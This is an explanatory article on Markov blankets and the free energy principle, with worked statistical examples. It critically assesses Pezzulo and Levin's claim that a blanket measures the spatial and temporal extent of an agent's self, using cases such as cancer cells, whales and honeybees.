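# Nested Markov Blankets as a Measure of an Agent's Spatial Extent, and the Instrumentalist Critique

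## What a Markov blanket is and why it is used to draw boundaries

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. Once the state of the blanket is known, the variables outside it give no further information about those inside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, in work on how machines can reason under uncertainty. A programmer can estimate a variable from its blanket alone and ignore the rest of the network. Since 2013, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and a growing number of collaborators have treated the blanket as the boundary of a thing, such as a cell, an animal or a colony, and have used it to build a general account of how living systems perceive and act.

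Skin and membranes do not always settle where an agent ends or how far it reaches. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) writes that biologists still struggle to decide whether colonial organisms, or animals together with their resident microbes, are one individual or several, and he expects artificial systems to add harder cases. A statistical criterion is attractive because it requires only a list of variables and the probabilities that connect them, so it applies to anything, whatever its material. The main dispute in this field is whether a boundary drawn this way exists in the world or only in the scientist's model.

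### Screening off

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is in hand. In symbols, x and y are conditionally independent given z when

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y | z),

which is the same as p(x | y, z) = p(x | z). Statisticians say that z screens off x from y. The two may be closely related as long as z stays unknown, and the whole of that relation then disappears when z comes to light.

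*Memory and Markov Blankets* uses a simple case, a process without memory, as its common example. The present state of such a process fixes the probabilities of all future states, so the present screens off the past from the future and counts as a blanket between them. This blanket has no surface or location in space. The definition of a Markov blanket mentions neither, and much of the later argument comes from people reading one or the other into it.

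### Pearl's definition and the alarm network

Pearl worked with directed graphs in which each variable is a node and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the child depends directly on the parent. The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a version of Pearl's example of a household alarm. The alarm sounds when it detects movement, which may come from a burglar or a neighbour's cat, but a power surge can also set it off. The owner is away and has asked two neighbours, Gloria and John, to phone if they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

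That makes eight variables. If each can only be true or false, a full table of their joint probabilities needs 255 separate numbers. The graph cuts this to 18, because each variable needs probabilities only for the possible states of its own parents:

p(everything) = p(burglar) × p(cat) × p(surge) × p(tinnitus) × p(movement | burglar, cat) × p(alarm | movement, surge) × p(Gloria calls | alarm) × p(John calls | alarm, tinnitus).

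The blanket of "John calls" consists of its two parents, the alarm and the tinnitus, because the node has no children. An owner who knew the state of both could work out the chance of a call from John, and learning about burglars, cats or Gloria would not change it. The blanket of "movement" has four members: its parents, the cat and the burglar; its child, the alarm; and the alarm's other parent, the power surge.

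The surge belongs in that list, even though surges have nothing to do with movement, because the alarm is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Movement and surges are independent until someone learns whether the alarm rang. Suppose that each occurs on one night in ten and that the alarm rings whenever either does. It then rings on 19 nights in a hundred, and on a night when it rings the probability of movement is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. That probability rises to 100% if the electricity company reports that there was no surge, and falls back to 10% if it reports one. Because the surge is evidence about movement once the alarm is known, a blanket that included the alarm but not the surge would fail to make movement independent of everything outside it.

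Elsewhere in the network, conditioning on a variable removes a dependence instead of creating one. The cat and the alarm are related only through movement, so someone who already knows that something moved learns nothing more about the alarm from hearing that it was the cat. Likewise, Gloria and John tend to call together only because both respond to the alarm. Conditioning can therefore break a dependence or create one, depending on the direction of the arrows. This makes boundaries harder to find in data, because adding a variable to a candidate blanket can open a connection as easily as close one.

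All the other variables in a network together screen off a node trivially, because nothing remains outside them, so the interesting set is the smallest one that screens it off. Some authors reserve the name "Markov boundary" for this set. Bruineberg and colleagues call it the blanket, as do Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*, and the word has that sense here unless a looser one is flagged. Li and colleagues use screening off to help recover a graph of causes from data, which is slow when there are many variables. Where one group of variables screens off a second from a third, they split the problem in two, solve each half together with the screening group, and merge the results. The method works whether or not the screening group forms a wall around anything. The blanket of a node also depends on what the modeller put into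 the graph. For example, adding the battery in John's phone as a further cause of his calls expands the blanket of "John calls" from two members to three. Critics use facts like this to argue that blankets belong to models.

### A blanket in numbers

The smallest useful example has three variables, one internal, one in the blanket and one external, which follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables) with mean zero. The covariance matrix describes how the variables vary together. Its inverse, the precision matrix, shows which pairs remain linked once all the other variables are known, and a zero entry means that the pair is conditionally independent. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) show in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* that a Gaussian system has a Markov blanket exactly when the precision entries that join internal to external variables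 are all zero.

Take the precision matrix with rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2), in the order internal, blanket, external. The zeros in the corners are the blanket condition. Inverting it gives the covariance matrix, with rows (3/4, 1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/2, 3/4). The internal and external variables each have variance 3/4 and their covariance is 1/4, so they correlate at

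(1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3.

Inside and outside are plainly related. Now fix the value of the blanket variable. The covariance that remains between the other two is their original covariance minus the part that runs through the blanket:

1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 1 = 0.

The correlation drops from 1/3 to zero. Da Costa and colleagues use the same matrix with positive signs instead of negative ones, which reverses the sign of the correlations with the blanket variable but changes neither result.

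### From a fixed graph to a system that changes

Pearl's graphs are static and contain no loops, but an organism and its surroundings continuously act on each other. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, extended the blanket to such systems with an argument from physics. If the forces between the parts of a system have only a short range, distant parts cannot influence each other directly, and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. Friston concluded that blankets are almost inevitable in these systems, provided that the pattern of which parts influence which changes slowly compared with the states themselves. In Friston's view, the surface of a cell meets this condition, but a candle flame does not, because gas streaming off the flame destroys any arrangement of molecules almost at once.

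Friston also divided the blanket in two, giving four kinds of states. The table shows what can directly change each kind, apart from random fluctuations, and how Friston applies the scheme to a single cell.

| Kind of state | What moves it directly | In a single cell |
|---|---|---|
| External | external, sensory and active states | the surrounding medium |
| Sensory | external, sensory and active states | the membrane |
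| Active | sensory, active and internal states | filaments of the cell's skeleton, under the membrane |
| Internal | sensory, active and internal states | the interior |

External and internal states never influence each other directly. The sensory and active states together make up the blanket. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that the blanket has two parts because this is the smallest division that lets influence run one way through it, from sensory states inwards and from active states outwards, while keeping inside and outside independent. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) defines the sensory part of the boundary as whatever directly influences the inside but is not directly influenced by it, and the active part as whatever directly influences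 the outside but is not directly influenced by it. These definitions depend only on the direction of influence, so they don't require eyes or muscles.

The condition that the whole partition has to meet is Pearl's, applied to the new sets:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

Friston and colleagues argue that a Markov blanket counts as a boundary because a probabilistic description of the world offers only one way to tell a thing from its surroundings, namely facts about what is independent of what. If the inside and outside were fully independent, they would be two separate systems. Conditional independence allows them to be related, but only through something in between. This argument establishes the form a boundary must take if probabilities are all there is to work with, but not that everything of that form is a boundary. The alarm and the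 tinnitus screen off John's phone call from the rest of the network, for example, yet nobody would call them John's boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues use the terms "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets" to mark this difference between having the form of a boundary and being one.

A statement about probabilities also needs a distribution to be about. Friston and colleagues describe a changing system by the equation

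dx/dt = f(x) + ω,

in which x stands for all the states, f for their regular flow and ω for random fluctuations. In general the distribution over x shifts from moment to moment, and a thing defined by independence in a shifting distribution might exist only for an instant. They therefore use the steady-state density, the distribution that no longer changes once the system has settled into its characteristic range. The system itself keeps moving. A warm-blooded animal's temperature wanders all day, for instance, while the share of time it spends at each value stays much the same.

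The three Gaussian variables can be set in motion to show this. Let each decay towards zero at twice its own value while its neighbours push it:

- rate of change of internal = −2 × internal + blanket + noise
- rate of change of blanket = internal − 2 × blanket + external + noise
- rate of change of external = blanket − 2 × external + noise

Adding independent noise of the right strength to each line gives a steady state with exactly the precision matrix above. The first line does not contain the external variable and the third does not contain the internal one, and these missing terms correspond to the zeros in the corners of the matrix.

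The absence of direct influence between inside and outside does not always make them conditionally independent given the blanket. In a variant of the example, the blanket variable drives both of the others and neither acts back on it, with every variable decaying at a rate of one and every push of strength one. At steady state the inside and the outside again have a correlation of 1/3, but conditioning on the blanket's present value now lowers it only to 1/5. Both variables still depend on the blanket's earlier values, which its present value does not fully determine. Friston and colleagues exclude such cases with an extra condition on the part of the flow that circulates among equally probable states. Whether real systems meet conditions of this sort has to be tested.

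A later version of the theory avoids the difficulty by assigning probabilities to paths, which are histories of states over a period of time. The formula has the same form, but internal, external and blanket paths replace the momentary states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) develops this version without assuming that any steady state exists, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) also states it without assuming stationarity. If we know how all the states started and everything the blanket did afterwards, the internal path is uncertain only because of the noise acting on the internal states. That noise is assumed to be independent of the noise outside, so knowing the external path adds no information about the internal one. In the one-way example, the leftover correlation of 1/5 disappears when we condition on the blanket's full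 history instead of its present value.

This makes the blanket much easier to guarantee, but it also changes the claim. In the steady-state version, the membrane's current state is enough to screen off the cell's interior from its surroundings, whereas the path version may require the membrane's complete history. A system can therefore meet the path condition without meeting the steady-state one.

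### The free energy principle and active inference

The free energy principle is Friston's claim that a system which maintains a Markov blanket can be described as inferring the causes of its sensory states. This description relies on a function from the average internal state to the average external state, given the state of the blanket. Da Costa and colleagues call this function a synchronisation map. It exists only if blanket states with the same internal average also have the same external average. In the first Gaussian example, a blanket value of b gives an average of b/2 both inside and outside, even though the two are connected only through the blanket. There would be no such map if the external variable depended on the blanket but the internal one did not, because the internal average would stay at zero while the external average changed. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen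 Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) therefore treats the blanket as necessary but not sufficient for describing the system as making inferences.

Where a suitable correspondence exists, the internal state can stand for a probability distribution q over external states, which the theory calls a belief, in a technical sense that implies no thought or awareness. Variational free energy, a quantity borrowed from approximate statistical inference, is then

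F = D[q(external) ‖ p(external | blanket)] − ln p(internal, blanket).

The first term measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution given the blanket. Without the blanket condition, the correct distribution would also depend on the internal state. The second term is surprise, which is large when the system is in a state that is improbable for it. Since the first term is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise.

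Active inference is the account of perception and action built on this bound. Perception lowers F by bringing the belief closer to the correct distribution. Action lowers it by changing the world so that the system has its usual sensory states, as when a cold animal moves into the sun. More elaborate versions add planning, in which the agent chooses the course of action it expects to yield the lowest free energy later. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) applies the scheme to engineering. A machine's sensory and control signals form the blanket, and the agent repeatedly estimates its surroundings, chooses a control signal and uses it to alter the surroundings.

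The principle implies less about any particular organism than its vocabulary suggests. Even three coupled numbers have a synchronisation map, and no one would credit them with a view of the world. In the path version, Friston and colleagues write only that internal dynamics look "as if" they infer what is outside, since an observer never sees past the blanket. They also grant that the principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself predict the flight of any ball. Predictions come from the model a scientist writes down for a specific system.

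Levin proposed the cognitive light cone to describe how far an agent reaches, which the mathematics so far does not specify. The cone's edge is the most distant set of events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. A tick's cone barely extends beyond its own body, while a human's can include a planet and the coming decades. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe the cone as the size of the largest goal state that a system can pursue. They link it to the Markov blanket, which they regard as providing a statistical measure of the scale of a self.

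## The proposal that a blanket measures the scale of a self

Levin's account of the self began with goals. In the 2019 article, Levin defines an individual as the set of parts that work together towards a particular state of affairs, and compares individuals by the size of the largest state they can work towards. A system has a goal in this engineering sense if it compares its present condition with a set point and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. It need not be aware of doing so. Levin plots each individual on a diagram with time on one axis and the three dimensions of space combined on the other. The shape for a dog extends some way into the past, because dogs remember a good deal, but only a little way into the future or across space. He suggests that nobody could get a dog to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away.

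Levin's early discussion mentions Markov blankets only in passing. He repeats a suggestion that multicellular life arose because a cell surrounded by its own descendants has very predictable neighbours, and he calls the resulting body an informational shield, or Markov blanket, for the stem cell inside. Although this blanket is small, enclosing only one cell, Levin argues that a cell deep in a tissue can learn about more distant events than a cell on its own, because its neighbours pass signals along.

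Pezzulo and Levin make the much stronger claim that the blanket describes statistically how well an organism can model and control its environment, and so determines the span of its cognitive light cone. They write that because the blanket bounds the region an agent tries to manage, it provides "a statistical measure of the scale of its Self". They also describe the growth of capabilities from cells to whole organisms as an expansion and nesting of blankets, in which the larger blankets allow an agent to act at a distance.

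The proposal includes no formula for converting a blanket into a size, so it is not obvious what the measurement would consist of. At a minimum, a measure should give the larger of two selves the larger number. The question is whether any fact about a blanket does this.

### The argument in steps

Pezzulo and Levin do not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but their text and the work behind it suggest the following one:

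1. An agent maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings.
2. That boundary is a Markov blanket.
3. Through the blanket, the agent's internal states model and control what lies outside.
4. The agent's goals range over what it models and controls.
5. Therefore the blanket measures the scale of the agent's self.

The claim that agents maintain a boundary comes from biology. An organism continually produces and repairs the parts that keep it distinct from its environment. *The Markov blankets of life* describes this self-maintenance in terms of blankets, and uses that description to answer a puzzle that the biologist Francisco Varela raised. An organism has to separate itself from its environment, yet it would die if the two stopped exchanging energy. Conditional independence permits both, because the exchange can happen through the blanket.

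This premise is hard to dispute for organisms, but many things with boundaries are not agents. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa apply the same partition to microscopic particles, planets and people. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) assigns a cup a blanket consisting of its wall, rim and handle, although it treats this as a different kind of boundary from the one around the cup's user. If the size of a blanket gave the size of a self, Jupiter would have a larger self than any animal. A defender can fairly reply that the measure applies only to things that already qualify as agents, but then something other than the blanket has to identify them.

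A system with a boundary may not have a Markov blanket. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) points out that the founding papers on the free energy principle assume that sparse connections between inside and outside will produce screening off. This can fail, as in the one-way example above, where inside and outside never touched but kept a correlation of 1/5. Even where a blanket exists, it need not coincide with the skin, as *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) notes. That paper also raises the question of where the boundary lies when a skilled craftsman works with specialised tools. An organism also has many blankets at once. *Multiscale integration* describes them at scales from the parts of a cell to an entire species, and holds that the relevant ones depend on the investigation. A measure of the scale of "the" self would need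 a rule for choosing among them.

Da Costa and colleagues give the mathematical support for the claim about modelling and control. Besides the inference described earlier, they find that active states can work like generalised PID controllers, standard industrial devices that correct an error according to its present size, accumulated past and rate of change. The result covers very simple systems as well as sophisticated ones, so it is a poor guide to scale. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that thinking systems may differ from simpler ones in how richly structured their generative models are, meaning their probabilistic accounts of how external states and blanket states occur together. If they are right, two agents with equally large blankets could differ greatly in how much of the world they model.

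Pezzulo and Levin appeal to the "good regulator" theorem, which states roughly that anything able to control its environment adaptively must have, or embody, a model of it. They allow that such a model may be only a way of describing the organism's behaviour. The stronger reading, that the organism's internal organisation contains the model, needs evidence.

### Goals, knowledge and effects come apart

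The fourth premise ties goals to what an agent models and controls, but the work on light cones is inconsistent on this point. Levin originally confined the cone to events that a system can measure and tries to regulate. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which he published in 2022, warns against reading the diagram this way. Distances in the diagram represent the size of an agent's goals, not how far the agent can sense or act.

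*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, including Levin, 2022) goes further and draws two cones. One contains the physical states an agent could reach, and the other contains the states it cares about. An agent may care about something too distant in space or time for it ever to interact with, and it may be able to bring about many states that it doesn't care about.

Caring about something unreachable is probably not a goal in the engineering sense, since the agent cannot reduce the difference between how things are and how it wants them to be. But a less extreme case raises the same problem for the premise. In an example from Pezzulo and Levin, a person works to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. That person acts on the goal but will not live to measure most of the outcome, so the goal extends beyond the loop of sensing and correcting through which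 the blanket is supposed to define it.

An agent's actions can also have effects beyond its goals. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) considers robots whose designers draw the blanket around the robot and model only what matters for its task. The robot's actions also change things outside that model, and it does not intend those changes because none of its states represent them. For example, a cleaning robot that models only the floor can break a vase. The paper proposes defining the blanket from the environment's side so that the model includes such effects, which implies that a blanket drawn around the agent leaves them out.

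Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that whatever an agent learns and does goes through its blanket, and the conclusion does not follow from that. An island may do all its trade through a single harbour, but you cannot tell from the length of the quay how far the ships sail. The argument needs a further premise, that some property of the blanket increases with the distance of what the agent models, controls or wants. To look for such a property, we must first specify what is supposed to be large.

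### Five meanings of extent

The "scale" or "extent" of an agent could refer to any of these quantities:

- **The enclosed region**: the space that the internal states and the blanket occupy.
- **The capacity of the interface**: the number of blanket variables, or the amount of information they can carry.
- **The informed region**: the part of the world that the internal states carry information about.
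- **The reach of control**: the part of the outside world that the agent's actions can change by more than a stated amount.
- **The scope of goals**: the region and period that contain the states the agent works to bring about.

The blanket and its contents determine the enclosed region and the capacity of the interface. The informed region and the reach of control also depend on how the world beyond the blanket behaves. The scope of goals depends on the agent's set points, which may concern things inside the blanket or far outside it. The cognitive light cone depicts this scope.

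A blue whale can weigh over a hundred tonnes, more than a thousand times as much as a human being, so its enclosed region is far larger. It also has far more skin on which to place sensors. It is less clear which has the larger informed region. The low calls of large whales carry a very long way under water, so a whale can probably hear from farther away than an unaided human ear can, but humans also have telescopes. Humans rank higher on reach of control and scope of goals, since a person with a telephone can start machinery on another continent and can make plans for people not yet born. Ranking the two selves by enclosed region would therefore put them in the wrong order by the light cone's standard.

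A defender might enlarge the human's blanket to include the telephone and the telescope, but this would not fix the measure, because we would be choosing the larger blanket based on the longer reach we already knew about. Whether a mind's boundary can move outwards like that is a separate dispute.

A different difficulty arises with the honeybee, which Pezzulo and Levin cite as an animal that may pursue sophisticated navigational goals over a relatively large area while having little temporal depth. Someone who has not left the house for a month but is working out how to pay for a grandchild's education has goals that are smaller in space than the bee's but larger in time. To say which self is bigger overall, we would need a way to convert between kilometres and years, and a blanket does not supply one. A steady-state blanket is a relation between variables at a single moment, so it has no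 duration to compare. The path version covers a stretch of time, but the observer chooses its length.

### The cell that stops cooperating

Cancer is Levin's most developed example, and it shows the quantities moving in different directions within a single cell. Healthy cells in a tissue exchange electrical and chemical signals through gap junctions, channels that directly connect the interiors of neighboring cells. In Levin's account, these signals bind the cells into a larger self that builds and repairs organs over many decades. A cell that closes its junctions is cut off from the collective and returns to the concerns of a single-celled organism. Levin insists that the cell has not become more selfish, since it looks after its own self just as healthy cells do, but that self is now only one cell wide.

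The table applies the five quantities to Levin's description.

| Quantity | While the cell cooperates | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed region | one cell | one cell |
| Capacity of the interface | high, with open junctions to its neighbours | lower, with the junctions shut |
| Informed region | distant parts of the tissue, through relayed signals | immediate surroundings |
| Reach of control | mostly its share of the tissue's upkeep | possibly the whole body, if the cancer spreads |
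| Scope of goals | an organ or body, over decades | one cell, over perhaps a year |

The enclosed region stays the same while the scope of goals collapses. The reach of control may even grow, since a cell that once helped to maintain a small patch of tissue can now help to kill the animal. The capacity of the interface falls along with the scope of goals, which makes this the most encouraging row in the table for the proposal. The row shows that what passes through a boundary can matter to an agent's goals, but not that capacity tracks the scope of goals in general, because a cell might have many open channels to neighbours that coordinate nothing.

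Levin also reports experimental support for the role of communication. In genetically normal tadpoles, researchers made ordinary pigment cells metastatic by reducing the voltage across the membranes of a particular population of cells. In other experiments, they increased that voltage and stopped human cancer genes from causing tumours. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* adds that flatworms and salamanders resist cancer even though they regenerate readily, and that embryonic and regenerating tissue can bring cancer cells back under control. These findings fit the view that signals from the collective keep cells working on large goals. They support Levin's account of the self, but not the use of a Markov blanket to measure it, because none of them involved estimating a blanket.

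The choice of blanket is also a problem. According to Pezzulo and Levin, each cell in a body keeps its own blanket, and the organism has a larger one around all of them. The cell therefore has its own blanket both before and after it turns cancerous. To describe its self as shrinking from a body to a cell, we have to use the organism's blanket for the earlier time and the cell's for the later one. Our only reason to switch is that the cell's goals have changed, so we are using the goals to choose the blanket, when the proposal requires us to infer the goals from the blanket.

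### Reach along a line of cells

A small calculation separates the reach of control from everything about the interface. Imagine an agent with some internal variables, one sensory variable and one active variable. Next to it is a long row of cells, numbered outwards. When the agent raises its active variable by one unit, the first cell changes by r, and each later cell changes by r times as much as the one before. The change in cell n is then

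change in cell n = rⁿ.

Say that a cell lies within reach if it changes by at least 0.1. With r = 0.5, the changes are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the agent reaches 3 cells. With r = 0.9 the influence dies away much more slowly. It is still 0.109 at cell 21 and drops to 0.098 at cell 22, so the agent reaches 21 cells. In general, the reach is the largest whole number n that satisfies

n ≤ ln(0.1) ÷ ln(r).

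With r = 0.99 it comes to 229 cells.

Only the medium outside the agent differs between these cases. The agent has the same internal variables and the same interface, and the blanket screens off its interior from the row of cells for every value of r. If the cells do not act back on the agent, the joint probabilities of its internal and blanket states are also identical. Any number computed from those states must then be the same in all three cases, so it cannot be 3, 21 and 229 respectively.

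Real agents usually receive some feedback. If the cells acted back on the sensory variable, its behaviour might depend on the reach r, and an observer could perhaps estimate r from long enough recordings at the interface. But that estimate would come from measuring how the surroundings respond, not from the existence of a blanket at the interface.

The full set of probabilities, including those for distant cells, would show how strongly each cell correlates with the agent's behaviour, but correlation does not establish control. If daylight drives both the agent and cell 200, the two will correlate although neither affects the other. Finding the reach of control requires changing the active variable independently of its usual causes and observing which cells change.

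The answer also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 extends the reach from 3 cells to 6 when r = 0.5, and from 21 to 43 when r = 0.9. A reach therefore means little without its threshold. If r is greater than one, the effect grows from cell to cell and the reach in this simple model is unlimited. Pezzulo and Levin describe something similar in biology, where a single cell influences its surroundings over a few millimetres, but such short-range interactions can compound into much wider effects.

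The calculation does not include the agent's goals. An agent that reaches 21 cells may have a set point only for cell 2 and disturb the others by accident. Another may keep trying to correct cell 30 without ever noticeably changing it.

### The limit that screening does impose

The one solid link between a blanket and what an agent can know comes from information theory. The mutual information between two variables, written I(x; y), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(x; y | z), is the information that x and y still share once z is given, and it is zero exactly when z screens off x from y.

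The information that the interior and the blanket together carry about the outside can be split up in two ways. We can count the blanket's contribution first and then whatever the interior adds, or start with the interior:

I(blanket; external) + I(internal; external | blanket) = I(internal; external) + I(blanket; external | internal).

*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* states the screening condition for a brain, whose blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, and for a bacillus. Where the condition holds, the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so

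I(internal; external) ≤ I(blanket; external).

In words, the inside of an agent cannot carry more information about the outside than its blanket does.

The three-variable Gaussian system from earlier gives a case with numbers, since its precision matrix has the zeros that *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) also requires of a blanket. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). The internal and external variables correlate at 1/3, which gives

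I(internal; external) = −½ ln(1 − 1/9) ≈ 0.059 nats.

The squared correlation between the blanket and the external variable is 1/3, so

I(blanket; external) = −½ ln(1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.203 nats.

The interior thus holds about 29% of the information available at the interface. The remaining 0.144 nats is the information the blanket would add for someone who already knew the internal state.

This result is a real constraint and is useful for some purposes. At any moment, a blanket of N two-valued variables can carry at most N bits about the outside, and an interior that it screens off can have no more information about the outside than that. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, derive a similar limit from quantum theory. They treat the boundary between a system and its environment as an array of N two-valued elements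 that each side alternately sets and reads, and conclude that it limits the exchange of information to N bits. They describe this boundary as an abstract construct, not a physical surface.

The limit concerns the amount of information, not distance. Suppose one thermometer measures the air in the room and another display shows a temperature sent by radio from Antarctica. If they are equally accurate, they carry the same amount of information about the temperatures they track, and the same limit applies to a person looking at either. A similar limit applies to action. An agent whose active part has only two settings can choose between at most two courses of events at any moment, but its choice may determine whether a lamp is lit or whether a war begins.

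The bound also depends on whether the blanket screens off the interior, and memory often prevents that if we look only at the present moment. Someone who has just closed their eyes still knows where the furniture is, though the current state of their retinas carries almost no information about it. The interior then holds more information than the present state of the interface can account for. To restore the inequality, we have to use the blanket's history, as in the path version of the theory, so capacity builds up over time. A two-valued sensor that an agent reads once a second can take in up to 86,400 bits in a day, so an old agent with a narrow interface may know more than a young one with a wide interface.

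Fields and colleagues distinguish this limit from the size of the self. In the framework they adopt, a self is a model made by some observer, which may be the system itself. The model includes a space in which the system operates, a particular cognitive light cone, and the skills the system uses to navigate that space. They stress that the extent of a self is not obvious from an organism's skin or a cell's membrane, and that somebody has to construct it. They also argue, from a theorem about what a system can learn about its own workings, that the environment can determine a system's cone better than the system can. These claims fit poorly with the idea that the span of the cone can be read from the blanket.

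### What can be said for the proposal

The whale and the honeybee may seem to refute more than Pezzulo and Levin meant to claim. They describe the cone in space and time as a useful approximation to something with many dimensions: the spatial range of control, the depth of memory and anticipation, the size and complexity of goals, the variety of means for reaching them, the structure of the problems an agent faces, and the range of other beings it cares for. These dimensions are related, they write, but do not necessarily vary together. An agent can therefore be large in one respect and small in another, so it was unfair to demand a single ranking of bee and human.

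This is a good defence of the light cone, but it makes the blanket harder to use as a measure of a self. A profile with half a dozen dimensions needs a measurement for each, and Pezzulo and Levin do not explain how to get any of them from a partition into internal, external, sensory and active variables. The information bound limits what an agent can know through a given interface, but it does not determine how far ahead the agent plans or how many ways it has of getting what it wants.

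Pezzulo and Levin's wording suggests another defence. They write that the blanket bounds a region of a "problem space", which need not be physical space. For a cell regulating its metabolism, this space might consist of chemical concentrations. Perhaps we should draw the blanket around all the variables that an agent manages, wherever they are, so that it matches the agent's goals by design. But Pezzulo and Levin don't use "blanket" this way elsewhere. In their example, a bacterium's goals concern the local concentration of sugar, which is outside the cell and therefore an external state. If we moved the sugar inside the blanket to make the measure work, we would need to know the bacterium's goals before we could draw its boundary.

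The proposal works best when an agent's goal concerns its own body. A salamander that loses a limb regrows one and stops when the limb is complete. The tissue as a whole evidently has a limb-sized set point, which no single cell has. The goal concerns a region inside the organism's boundary, and both that region and the organism are far larger than a cell. Groups of cells also make some decisions as units. Levin reports that when experimenters disturb the signals that establish an embryo's left and right, whole regions take on one identity at random, instead of each cell doing so separately and producing a speckled pattern. Levin developed the cone largely from such examples, in which the boundary of the body is a fair guide to the scope of the goal. The boundary is no longer a fair guide when the goal concerns something outside the body, as it does even for a bacterium looking for sugar.

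Pezzulo and Levin caution that nesting is only one possible statistical description of how scales depend on each other. It does not necessarily imply progress towards wider agency, they add, since higher and lower levels may compete or lose contact. They acknowledge that critics urge care in applying blankets, especially nested ones, to biological categories, and that debate continues over how far the formalism extends from cells to organisms and social groups. They also accept that both the blanket and the light cone may eventually need replacing.

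With these cautions, the proposal reduces to two more modest claims that are easier to defend. A blanket identifies the interface through which an agent knows and acts, and it limits how much can pass. In bodies that grow by joining cells together, larger enclosed wholes often pursue larger goals. The second claim is an empirical generalisation, and testing it would require a way to measure goals without using blankets. Levin suggests disturbing a system, seeing which state it works to restore, and recording how far away and how long afterwards it still makes the effort. Researchers could do this for single cells, tissues and whole animals, and then check how closely the results correlate with the size of what each one encloses.

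## How smaller blankets combine into larger ones

To compare the goals of cells, tissues and animals with the size of what each one encloses, we need a way to decide which enclosures to count. The free energy literature does this by nesting smaller blankets inside larger ones. According to *The Markov blankets of life*, cells assemble into tissues, tissues into organs and organs into organisms, and each must have its own blanket, or we could not tell one organ from another. Organisms also belong to social groups and ecosystems. A large blanket and its contents are therefore made of smaller blankets and their contents.

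*The Markov blankets of life* argues for this structure without showing that it would arise by itself. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, gives a procedure for deriving each level from the one below. He uses "particle" for any set of internal states together with their blanket, whatever its size. A state at one level is a pattern in the blanket states of a particle at the level below, and those states are in turn patterns in the blankets of smaller particles. Because every level is derived in the same way, Friston does not have to specify what the smallest things are.

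### From one level to the next

The procedure starts from the equations of motion for all the states in a system:

1. Record how strongly a small change in each state alters the rate of change of every other state. The table of these numbers is called the Jacobian.
2. Pick the state with the densest connections to the rest and make it an internal state. Add closely connected neighbours, up to a number that the modeller sets.
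3. Find the blanket of these internal states by Pearl's rule. The internal states and their blanket form one particle.
4. Repeat with the leftover states until every state belongs to a particle.
5. Remove the internal states. Replace each by its average value given the blanket, and treat departures from that average as noise.
6. Summarise each blanket by the collective patterns that fade most slowly after a disturbance, and treat the quick ones as noise too.
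7. Use the slow patterns as the states of a new, smaller system, and begin again.

Removing the internal states is reasonable because other particles have no direct contact with them. Physicists call this kind of repeated rescaling "renormalisation", and it requires the equations to keep the same form at every level.

A cell with one sensory state s, one internal state m and one active state a shows how this works. Leaving out the noise, let

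- rate of change of s = −2s + a
- rate of change of m = 10s − 10m
- rate of change of a = m − 2a

The internal state follows s so quickly that we can replace it with s, which turns the last line into s − 2a. In the two remaining equations, the average of s and a decays at a rate of one and their difference at a rate of three. After one unit of time, 37% of a disturbance to the average is left, but only 5% of a disturbance to the difference. The procedure keeps the average and treats the difference as noise, so it describes the cell by one number instead of three. If the active state of a neighbouring cell also pushes s with a strength of 0.2, the neighbour's average pushes this cell's average with a strength of 0.1. The new equation again consists of decay, a push from a neighbour and noise. A thousand such cells become a thousand connected numbers, and we can look for blankets among them.

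Friston tried the procedure on a simulated soup of 128 large molecules, similar to the one in his 2013 paper. The procedure grouped 896 states into 128 particles, then into 18, and finally into two. He likens the 18 particles to cells and the last level to a colony of bacteria. Only five of the 18 had any internal states, and only one of the final two did. Friston set the number of internal states per particle in advance, at one, four and one for the three levels, so the count of 18 "cells" depends on his settings as well as on the soup.

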